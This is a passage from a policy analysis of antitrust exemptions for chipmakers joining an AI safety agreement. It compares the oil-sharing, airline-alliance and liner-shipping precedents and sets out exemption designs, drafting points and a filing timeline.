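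Since 1998 the American defence has also covered company plans that help carry out a coordinated release of stocks that governments hold or control. It is unclear whether any company relied on the defence in 2026. Such a release needs less cooperation between competitors because governments decide how much to sell.

The precedent therefore shows that two competition authorities can approve and monitor the same scheme for decades, but not how its most cartel-like part would have worked in a crisis or how a court would have treated that part.

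The treaty would not have given the companies a defence of sovereign compulsion, the claim that a government forced them to act. The treaty binds governments, the IEA's decisions do not bind companies, and most of the companies' help was voluntary. A company that had volunteered to reroute a tanker could hardly have used this defence in a country that had not cleared the scheme.

### Airline alliances across the Atlantic

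Airlines in the closest alliances set fares and schedules together and share the revenue, whichever of them flies the plane. Competitors that did this without permission would risk prosecution in the United States. US law lets the Transportation Department approve such agreements and grant immunity from antitrust law. It can approve an agreement that substantially reduces competition only if the agreement meets a serious transport need or brings important public benefits, and no less restrictive alternative would achieve the same result. Those benefits may include benefits to foreign policy and international comity.

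The department gave the first such immunity to the Dutch airline KLM and the American airline Northwest in 1993. Dean (2010) writes in *Alliances, Immunity, and the Future of Aviation* that immunity had since become one of the most controversial issues in aviation policy.

The US government used antitrust immunity for airline alliances partly to win "Open Skies" treaties, which let the airlines of both countries fly any route between them. The Department of Transportation granted immunity only to airlines from countries with such a treaty. GAO's *Transatlantic Aviation* (2004) found that the treaties had helped airlines build integrated alliances. The immunity thus served an aim that the two governments already shared, much as the oil companies' antitrust defence served the IEA treaty.

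#### How the two sides coordinated

The EU has no equivalent to this immunity, so the Commission assessed the same alliances under Article 101. In April 2009 it opened two cases. One concerned cooperation between the Star Alliance members Air Canada, Continental, Lufthansa and United, and the other concerned the Oneworld members American Airlines, British Airways and Iberia, according to Erdem & Erdem's *British Airways, American Airlines, and Iberia Commitments*.

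By then the authorities had a treaty that encouraged them to work together, the air transport agreement between the EU and the United States, which took effect provisionally in March 2008. It called for "compatible approaches on competition issues", according to the European Commission's *EU Commission and US Department of Transportation Publish Joint Report*. Under an annex to the agreement, the Commission and the US Department of Transportation began a joint study in March 2008 and published it on 16 November 2010, according to *The U.S. and EU Approaches to Global Airline Alliances*. The study compared the two legal systems and how competition worked in the two airline industries.

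The Oneworld case shows what this cooperation could achieve. American Airlines and British Airways had sought immunity before, but they withdrew in 2002 after the department wanted them to give up 224 weekly slots (rights to take off or land at a particular time) at London's Heathrow airport, enough for 16 daily return flights.

The 2008 agreement opened Heathrow to more transatlantic airlines. When the airlines applied again, the department examined the alliance as it would a merger and concluded that four daily pairs of slots would be enough, as the industry newsletter Aviation Strategy reported in 2010. On 14 July 2010 the Commission accepted binding commitments from the airlines, including slots at Heathrow or Gatwick for competitors on routes to Boston, New York, Dallas and Miami. The department granted its immunity six days later.

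Other alliances waited much longer for the second answer:

| Alliance | US immunity for the transatlantic venture | EU commitments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oneworld | July 2010 | July 2010 | 6 days |
| Star Alliance | July 2009 | May 2013 | Almost 4 years |
| SkyTeam | May 2008 | May 2015 | 7 years |

During those years the Star and SkyTeam airlines had immunity in the United States, while the European Commission could still decide that they were breaking EU law. The cooperation annex was already in place for most of that time, so a treaty on cooperation does not by itself produce aligned decisions. Both authorities probably have to be ready to decide at the same time, and the firms can help by giving both the same evidence and offering similar remedies.

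#### The different legal effects

The Commission granted no immunity to members of the three airline alliances, although Hand (2011) writes that they received it from both the department and the Commission. American immunity blocks private antitrust claims over the approved conduct. The European commitments gave no such protection, so a passenger could still sue in a national court. Firms in an AI safety agreement could easily make Hand's mistake if two authorities announced their decisions in the same week.

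The duration also differed. The Oneworld airlines gave their European commitments for ten years. In 2018, with the commitments close to expiring and the UK about to leave the EU, the CMA opened its own investigation because the routes served London. It was the third authority the airlines had to deal with, after they had satisfied two others.

American immunity usually has no fixed end date, although the department can review or withdraw it. The American Antitrust Institute (2019), which campaigns for stronger enforcement, urged the department to consider several competition issues before extending immunity to one joint venture. In September 2025 the department ordered Delta and Aeromexico to end their joint venture, mainly because it believed Mexico had broken the two countries' air agreement. The airlines challenged the order in court. A chipmaker could likewise lose a treaty-based exemption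 because of its government's actions.

The airline remedies were easy to supervise because officials could count the airport slots and see whether competitors used them. The closest equivalent for a foundry is reserved capacity. If the compulsory version of Agreement B, the common verification standard, shut out small designers that could not yet add the check, TSMC could promise to reserve 2,000 wafers a month for them for three years. An authority could confirm this from production records, which would be much harder to do for a promise to "preserve innovation".

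### Liner shipping, where the exemptions drifted apart

Container lines often share ships, so a line without enough cargo to fill its own vessel can buy space on a competitor's. The EU first exempted groups that do this, called consortia, from antitrust rules in 1995, reasoning that sharing fills ships better and passes some of the savings to customers (Macfarlanes, *European Commission removes safe harbour for shipping liners*, 2023). The 2009 version of the exemption covered groups that had a combined market share below 30% and did not fix prices or divide markets (MarineLink, *Cargo Shipping to Lose EU Antitrust Exemption from 2024*, 2023).

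The EU also used to allow "conferences", in which shipping lines agreed on prices, but it ended that exemption in 2008. In the United States, lines still file their agreements with the Federal Maritime Commission under the Shipping Act of 1984, and filed agreements that take effect are exempt from antitrust law, even if they cover rates. The agency can ask a court to stop an agreement that unreasonably raises prices or reduces service. Japan also still exempts shipping agreements, under a law its transport ministry administers. Korea's law allows joint rates too, but its courts have let the KFTC pursue the lines.

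The European Commission extended its exemption for liner shipping consortia in 2014 and 2020. In October 2023 it announced that it would let the exemption lapse on 25 April 2024, according to HFW's *European Commission decides not to extend the Liner consortia block exemption regulation* (2023). PortCalls' *EC ends liner shipping consortia antitrust exemption* reports that the Commission's review found that in 2020–2023 the exemption had saved carriers little money and that smaller lines found it increasingly hard to work together and compete with the large ones. The Loadstar, a freight news site, quotes the Commission's conclusion that the exemption no longer met its tests of "effectiveness, efficiency and EU added value".

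Carriers can still share ships in Europe, but they now have to judge for themselves whether each agreement complies with the general EU rules. The industry expected a period of uncertainty but also expected sharing to continue under those rules, according to the trade magazine DCN. A group that shares ships from Shanghai to both Los Angeles and Rotterdam can file the Los Angeles part of its arrangement in Washington, but must assess the Rotterdam part itself under Article 101.

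These exemptions diverged because each served one jurisdiction's transport policy and followed its own timetable. The United States never joined the 1974 UN convention that regulated the conferences, so the convention could not keep American and European rules aligned. The expiry date of the European exemption made the Commission check whether customers were benefiting, but nobody had to check how ending the exemption would affect an agreement that also covered other countries. Chipmakers with exemptions in four jurisdictions should expect one to end early, and should design the agreement so that it can continue without the firms or sales that exemption covered.

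### How the three schemes compare

| | Oil sharing | Airline alliances | Liner shipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty aim | Sharing oil in a crisis | Open Skies | None that all the major jurisdictions shared |
| Supervisor | The IEA, with American and European monitors at meetings | US Transportation Department and the Commission, in separate cases | A separate regulator in each country |
| Scope | Mainly a declared emergency | Named airlines | In the EU, any group with less than 30% of the market |
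| Records | Transcripts and logs | Airlines' reports and traffic data | Filed agreements in the United States; no filing under the EU exemption |
| Expiry | Two years at first in the United States; ten in the EU | Usually none in the United States; ten years for Oneworld's EU commitments | EU exemption lapsed in 2024 |

The treaties seem to have mattered most, since they gave each authority a reason to want the same result. But this rests on only three cases, and aviation and oil already had specialist regulators. A joint body also worked best when its task was narrow. The monitors in Paris could follow named experts handling particular cargoes, but struggled when companies asked for protection for their everyday trading.

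Agreement A fits the oil model fairly well, because a central body would collect reports from competitors and monitors could watch what it sent back. Agreement B needs a simpler setup, and an authority would mainly have to check that outsiders could use the standard. None of these schemes is a real precedent for Agreement C, the joint supply limit, because the oil and airline schemes aimed to keep oil and flights available, whereas Agreement C would withhold chips.

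Taiwan took no part in either jointly supervised scheme. It is not a member of the IEA, and the airline cases involved only American, Canadian and European carriers. A joint scheme for chips would be the first to depend on a company whose government most of the other governments involved do not officially recognise. The unofficial offices could sign the necessary documents, as they did for the memorandum with Japan, but the other governments would first have to agree to let Taiwanese officials supervise alongside their own.

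## Designing matching exemptions across countries

Governments that want chipmakers in a safety agreement could align their competition laws in advance, instead of leaving each firm to get its own clearances. The table compares five designs. The times are rough estimates, based mostly on how long similar steps have taken.

| Design | Who must act | Likely time | Agreements it could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
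| US exemption that foreign firms join after clearance at home | Congress, then each firm's home authority | 6–12 months after the US law passes | A and B |
| Reciprocity clause in a US exemption | Congress, and other legislatures if the clause demands matching laws | None extra for a mild clause; years for a strict one | A and B, in the United States only |
| Mutual recognition of clearances | Every legislature, and probably the EU's treaty-makers | Many years | In practice, only shared test results for B and audits for A |
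| Treaty or joint declaration that each country enacts | Governments, then legislatures or authorities | 2–9 years | A and B |
| Government mandates that replace the agreement | Ministries, and legislatures where powers are missing | About a year under existing powers | C, compulsory B and part of A |

### Joining a US exemption after clearance at home

Under this design, Congress would open its exemption to foreign firms, but each firm could use it only after its home authority had cleared the agreement. Samsung would need a decision from the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), and TSMC would need one from Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission. Only one legislature would have to act, and the US government would not have to interpret other countries' laws.

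Even Congress alone may be slow to act. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold the new Senate by 56 to 44, short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills, and President Trump could veto whatever passes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan AI laws but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

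Congress would have to define home clearance broadly. Japan and the EU have no general approval procedure, so Tokyo Electron and ASML could never qualify if the statute required formal approval. A written statement that the home authority does not intend to act should be enough.

The design gives no protection in third countries. The members might also start at different times. If Micron and Intel began work on Agreement B, the common verification standard, in March and TSMC could not join until September, the two American companies might already have chosen a location check that suited their own factories. A common start date would prevent that. Agreement C, the joint supply limit, would probably fail at the first step, because no home authority is likely to clear it.

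### The US reciprocity clause

A reciprocity clause gives foreign firms a benefit only if their home country treats others comparably. American antitrust law already has one in U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1993). Congress first passed the Act in 1984 to cover joint research, extended it to joint production in 1993, and added standards bodies in 2004.

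The Act reduces liability without removing it. Courts must weigh a joint venture's benefits and harms instead of treating it as illegal per se. If the venture has notified the government, a successful claimant recovers only its actual loss, with interest and costs. A buyer that proved a loss of $20 million would get about $20 million instead of $60 million. A claimant who sues frivolously may have to pay the defendant's legal costs.

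The wording of the reciprocity clause appears in the U.S. Code's *Application of section 4303 protections to production of products, processes, and services* (2020). It applies only to joint production and sets two conditions:

1. The venture's main production facilities must be in the United States.
2. Every party, and everyone who controls a party, must be American or come from a country whose law gives Americans antitrust treatment "no less favorable" than it gives its own nationals in joint production.

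Taiwan could meet the second condition without matching American law, as long as it treats Micron as well as it treats TSMC, even if it is strict with both. The competition laws of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the EU generally apply to domestic and foreign firms alike, so all four would probably meet the condition. If Congress copied the clause into S. 5105, the pending US bill, it would reassure some voters but would not prompt any other country to pass an exemption.

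A stricter clause could require a matching exemption abroad. Samsung would then lose its American protection until Korea's National Assembly passed one, which Samsung cannot control, and every country might wait for another to go first. The existing clause also names no official to decide which countries qualify. A court would have to decide this during a damages suit, perhaps with each side presenting its own account of Korean law, as happened with Chinese law in the vitamin C case.

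The Act is already useful for part of Agreement B. The reciprocity clause does not apply to joint research, so TSMC and Samsung could develop and test a location check together and file a notification for the project. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict what members produce outside the venture, so it would not cover a promise to build the check into every chip, and it would not cover any part of Agreement C.

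The chipmakers could work through a standards body instead. The Act limits damages against such a body, but companies that take part and stand to benefit commercially still face triple damages.

### Recognizing each other's clearances

Under mutual recognition, a clearance from one participating authority would count with all the others. Samsung, for example, would apply to the KFTC, and the European Commission and the Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC) would accept the result.

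Having each country accept the others' exemptions would be the most convenient design for firms but the hardest for governments to adopt. Authorities cannot waive their own statutes, so every legislature would have to act. In the EU, the four conditions for an exemption are in the treaty, which ranks above agreements with other countries, so the Commission probably could not replace its own assessment with a Korean one. Even an agreement that only provides for consultation takes time. The EU and the UK finished negotiating theirs in October 2024 and signed it in February 2026.

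The main danger is that firms would apply to the authority that was easiest to persuade. A country that buys HBM but makes none would have to accept the judgement of a country whose largest companies sell it.

Governments could more easily recognize each other's evidence. The EU and the United States have accepted some of each other's product testing since the late 1990s. For Agreement B, a laboratory in Taiwan could test whether a chip answers a location challenge correctly, and authorities elsewhere could rely on its report. For Agreement A, the warning exchange, one auditor could check the monitor's records for all the authorities. Each authority would still make its own decision.

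### A treaty or joint declaration

Governments could also agree on one text and each put it into national law, but this could take years. After the 1974 treaty, the companies in the oil-sharing scheme waited about two years for usable protection and nine for a formal EU exemption, even though an embargo had frightened their governments into acting.

A joint declaration would be faster because legislatures do not have to ratify it, but it would not change any competition law. Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance* reports that the Netherlands has joined a US-led alliance on the AI supply chain. The alliance's members could add a statement on safety cooperation and then exempt that cooperation under their own laws, by statute or, in the EU, by block exemption. Taiwan could pass a matching law and exchange letters through its unofficial offices.

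The design suits Agreements A and B. It could also cover Agreement C in countries whose legislatures expressly allowed it, but not in the EU, where the treaty's four conditions would still apply.

When such a scheme fails, it is usually because each legislature edits the text. Suppose Korea exempted alerts that name a customer, while Japan exempted them only if the monitor told the customer first. The exchange would have to follow the Japanese rule everywhere or run two systems. Governments may also leave if they feel pressured. Tom's Hardware warns that members of the chip alliance may trade dependence on China for closer oversight by Washington.

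### Government mandates instead of an agreement

Each government could order its own firms to do what the agreement would have required. This can be quick where governments already have the legal powers. The United States restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and similar Japanese and Dutch licence requirements took effect nine and eleven months later.

Government mandates are the only realistic way to carry out Agreement C. If several governments put the same dangerous project on their control lists, each chipmaker could refuse to supply it without consulting the others. Governments could also require the location check in Agreement B, as the Chip Security Act is likely to do for advanced chips sent abroad. For Agreement A, each firm could report suspicious orders to its own ministry and the ministries could compare them, so Samsung and SK Hynix would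 learn nothing about each other's customers.

Not all governments have the necessary powers. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) compares the export-control laws of the main chip-producing countries. US allies often have no equivalent of the American blacklist of companies or of the rules that reach foreign-made products, but most can control exports of at least some advanced chips and equipment. Allen and Goldston therefore see allies' willingness and enforcement capacity as separate obstacles.

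Allies have reason to be unwilling. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes how the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop selling high-end lithography machines to China, which ASML opposed. Washington also pressed European governments to restrict parts for those machines, which would have affected the German companies Zeiss, Trumpf and BASF. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that under the Match Act, American officials would negotiate with allies for a period and then impose the controls extraterritorially.

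An ally that agrees under pressure may enforce as little as it can. Its public may also struggle to tell a safety rule from a trade restriction. A mandate for AI safety would be more convincing if it specified the danger and applied to American and Chinese projects alike.

### The case for matching exemptions

The argument for matching exemptions has four premises:

1. An AI safety agreement needs the foreign chipmakers.
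2. Legal risk deters them from joining.
3. An exemption in one country leaves the risk in the others.
4. Matching exemptions would not shelter a cartel.

Allen and Goldston give good evidence that non-US firms are needed. They cite an estimate by the consultancy Accenture that a chip's inputs may cross borders 70 times or more before the finished product reaches the customer. They also quote an American official who said in 2022 that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

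A sceptic could answer that the US government can give orders instead of asking. Since December 2024, its rules have covered some foreign chipmaking machines if they contain any chip made with American equipment, as nearly all chips are. Chip designers can also do more alone than they once admitted. Nvidia's new tracking requirement covers something that, according to Eastland, Nvidia and others in an industry group had called untested and possibly infeasible.

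A warning exchange depends on purchase records spread across companies in Taiwan, Korea and Japan, and US government orders would not bring those records together. The premise is therefore strong for Agreement A and weaker for a basic location check.

The evidence that legal risk deters chipmakers is thinner. Felstead reports concern inside AI labs, and Anthropic asked the US government in 2024 for guidance on safety cooperation, but no chipmaker appears to have said publicly that competition law kept it out of a safety agreement. TSMC may instead be unwilling to share customer data. Miller thinks even AI developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

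Felstead replies that the mere possibility of a case can deter firms even if they would win it. That is plausible for Samsung and SK Hynix, since a judge in the DRAM lawsuit has just counted their similar customer questions as evidence of conspiracy. Governments could easily test whether fear of a case is deterring the firms by offering guidance on Agreement A. If the firms received a favorable answer and still stayed out, they probably had another reason.

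The third premise is nearly certain as a matter of law, because the EU, US and Korean courts have all refused to treat foreign permission as a defence. An invented example shows why one exemption helps so little. Suppose that an agreement faces a 10% chance of a case in each of five jurisdictions, independently of the others:

| Jurisdictions with an exemption | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|
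| None | 41% |
| The United States | 34% |
| The United States, South Korea and Taiwan | 19% |
| All five | 0% |

Real cases are not independent, because authorities often investigate the same cartel after one firm reports it. That makes a single case somewhat less likely than the table suggests and several at once more likely. The 10% is also much too high for an open, voluntary version of Agreement B and much too low for Agreement C. No authority is known to have prosecuted a genuine safety agreement, but this is weak evidence that the risk is low, since few such agreements exist.

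The weakest premise is that matching exemptions would not shelter a cartel. Competition laws currently overlap, which limits the harm from any one authority's mistakes. Authorities in several places punished the same firms for the display cartel, but Taiwan, where the manufacturers had met, did not. If five jurisdictions adopted an exemption with the same loophole, all five would miss the same abuse.

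Supporters can reply that an exemption need not cover prices, volumes or capacity, and that an independent monitor would see what the members exchanged. That is a reasonable answer for Agreements A and B if at least one authority keeps the power to object. It does not work for Agreement C, because the whole purpose of that agreement is to limit supply, which would raise prices even if every member acted in good faith.

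### Who would object, and how good their objections are

A European AI company has good reason to call a slowdown self-serving, because the American labs asked for one when they were already ahead, and a limit on new training runs would help keep them there. PYMNTS, citing The Hill, reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology firms have asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime.

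European firms can also say that they already work under safety rules. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, observes that much of what Amodei is asking for became law in Europe in August 2025, and that he does not say so. Perlman (2026), in *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, reports that Europe's top competition enforcer has argued that competition reduces AI risk. That may be true when customers can see which products are unsafe, but it is less convincing for risks to people who never bought the product.

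These objections are very strong against Agreement C. A small developer would lose its chips for refusing tests that a large lab could easily afford, and the large lab would keep its lead. Governments could partly answer the objections by applying any limit only to the largest training projects, wherever they are, and by paying for the tests. The objections matter much less for a warning exchange or an open standard that small chip designers can meet.

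To buyers in other countries, an exemption agreed among the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could look like a producers' club, because the sellers are based there. Suppose Indian companies spent $10 billion a year on accelerators and Agreement C raised prices by 5%. They would pay an extra $500 million a year for the same chips, and the profits would go abroad. India would also benefit from any reduction in the risk of a catastrophe, which might be worth the money, but it would have had no say in the exemption.

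Countries have often exempted export cartels from their own competition law because foreigners pay the higher prices. Buyers' governments will remember that, and some, such as India and Brazil, can apply their competition laws to foreign conduct that affects their markets. The exempting governments should therefore consult the main buying countries and publish an estimate of the cost to each.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of antitrust experts opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that guidance is easier to correct than a statute when technology changes. At least one would have considered an exemption for explicit coordination, to avoid a slippery slope.

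One of the experts cited *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a 1978 US Supreme Court case. The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering work would endanger the public. The justices rejected this defence because it assumed that competition itself was harmful. On that reasoning, an American agency probably could not approve Agreement C in a guidance letter, because the agreement's benefit also comes from suppressing competition. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, treats a joint pause by AI labs as a hard case, and a limit imposed by the labs' suppliers would be a harder one.

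Outside the United States, supporters of guidance are probably right that it is enough for Agreement A and the voluntary form of Agreement B. Huijts's *Pacing Frontier AI Models* and the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* article *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) both look for forms of cooperation that would fit Article 101 as it stands. Inside the United States, guidance does not stop private claims for triple damages, so chipmakers have a better reason to want a narrow exemption there. Legislators elsewhere could wait to see whether guidance fails before they write an exemption.

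### Drafting points

A government that writes an exemption has to decide which firms and countries qualify. The text should say that it covers foreign companies, which have to rely on a general definition under S. 5105. The "no less favorable" test from the production Act is a sensible condition, and the government should publish an official list of qualifying countries so that firms can check it before they sign. The Act's other condition, that production take place in the United States, would exclude most of what TSMC and SK Hynix make. The Act also gives no damages protection to conduct that violates an existing antitrust order, which is a good rule to keep for companies with a cartel record.

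Authorities also need to be able to share what firms tell them. Because U.S. Senate drafters reserved S. 5105 notices for injunction cases, the Justice Department could probably not show one from Samsung and SK Hynix to the KFTC, even to ask whether the Koreans saw a problem. A better clause would do three things:

- It would let the department send the notice to listed authorities abroad, for the purpose of assessing the same agreement.
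- It would require those authorities to keep customer names and technical details confidential.
- It would forbid them to use the notice to punish conduct that the firms had honestly described and not yet begun.

Without the last rule, firms would write their notices as vaguely as possible. The authorities should remain free to investigate anything the notices leave out.

The exemption should also let listed foreign authorities object. If one objected in writing, with reasons, the exemption could lapse after 60 days for conduct that affects its country. Firms would keep their protection for earlier conduct. Under Agreement A, the monitor could stop sending alerts about customers there. Under Agreement B, members could make the location check optional on chips sold there. Agreement C would be harder to continue in part, because withholding chips from a developer in one country affects supply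 and prices in others. Only listed authorities should have this power, because otherwise any government could use it as a bargaining tool.

The production Act offers a good compromise between disclosure and confidentiality. Within 30 days of a filing, the government publishes the parties' names and a general description of their plans, and keeps the rest confidential. The parties can withdraw the filing before publication, but they then lose the protection. They must report any change in membership within 90 days. Under the secrecy rule in S. 5105, by contrast, a customer might never learn that it had lost its supply because of an agreement.

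Agreement A would also need an annual report showing how many alerts were issued, how many proved wrong, and how many customers lost supply afterwards. The report should leave out the warning signs. Small numbers could identify a customer, so the monitor might have to combine figures from several years or countries.

S. 5105 has no expiry date. A five-year limit would match the longest approval available in Taiwan and would make legislators check whether the exemption had worked. The oil companies' experience shows the risk of a sudden lapse, so the text should protect existing arrangements for perhaps six months after expiry, provided the firms use that time only to wind them down. Governments should review their exemptions together but need not end them on the same day.

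### A filing sequence for Agreement B

The open, voluntary form of Agreement B could start without any new exemption. The firms should have a standards body write the specification. The production Act protects a standards body only if it has open procedures, a balance of interests, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus, and those features would also help under the EU's guidelines. The body's own engineers should draft the text and take comments from each firm separately. The dates below assume drafting takes most of 2027.

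| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The standards body begins work |
| By 30 May 2027 | The body notifies the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, within the 90-day limit |
| Early January 2028 | The firms send the finished draft to the European Commission and ask for a guidance letter, with waivers that let authorities discuss it |
| 1 February 2028 | All members apply together in Taiwan and ask the Justice Department for a business review |
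| Early June 2028 | The firms apply to the KFTC, or ask it for an advance opinion |
| Early July 2028 | The firms ask the JFTC for a formal consultation |
| 1 August 2028 | Last date for Taiwan's answer, and the target for the others |
| 1 September 2028 | The firms sign the agreement and notify any joint testing project in the United States |
| By 1 October 2028 | US protection against triple damages begins for the testing project, and the firms start work |

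The firms should not sign until the authorities have answered, because any of them might ask for a change, such as a longer repair period for chips that fail the check. If the European Commission takes a long time, the firms could begin with chips sold outside Europe, although that would weaken the standard and some of those chips might still reach Europe.

If the specification could also switch off chips in large unapproved clusters, it would restrict how customers use their chips. The firms would therefore have to file the notice under S. 5105, if Congress had passed the bill by then, and get new answers from the other authorities.

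If Taiwan approved the agreement on 1 August 2028 for the full five years, the approval would end on 1 August 2033. The members would have to apply for an extension between 1 February and 1 May of that year.
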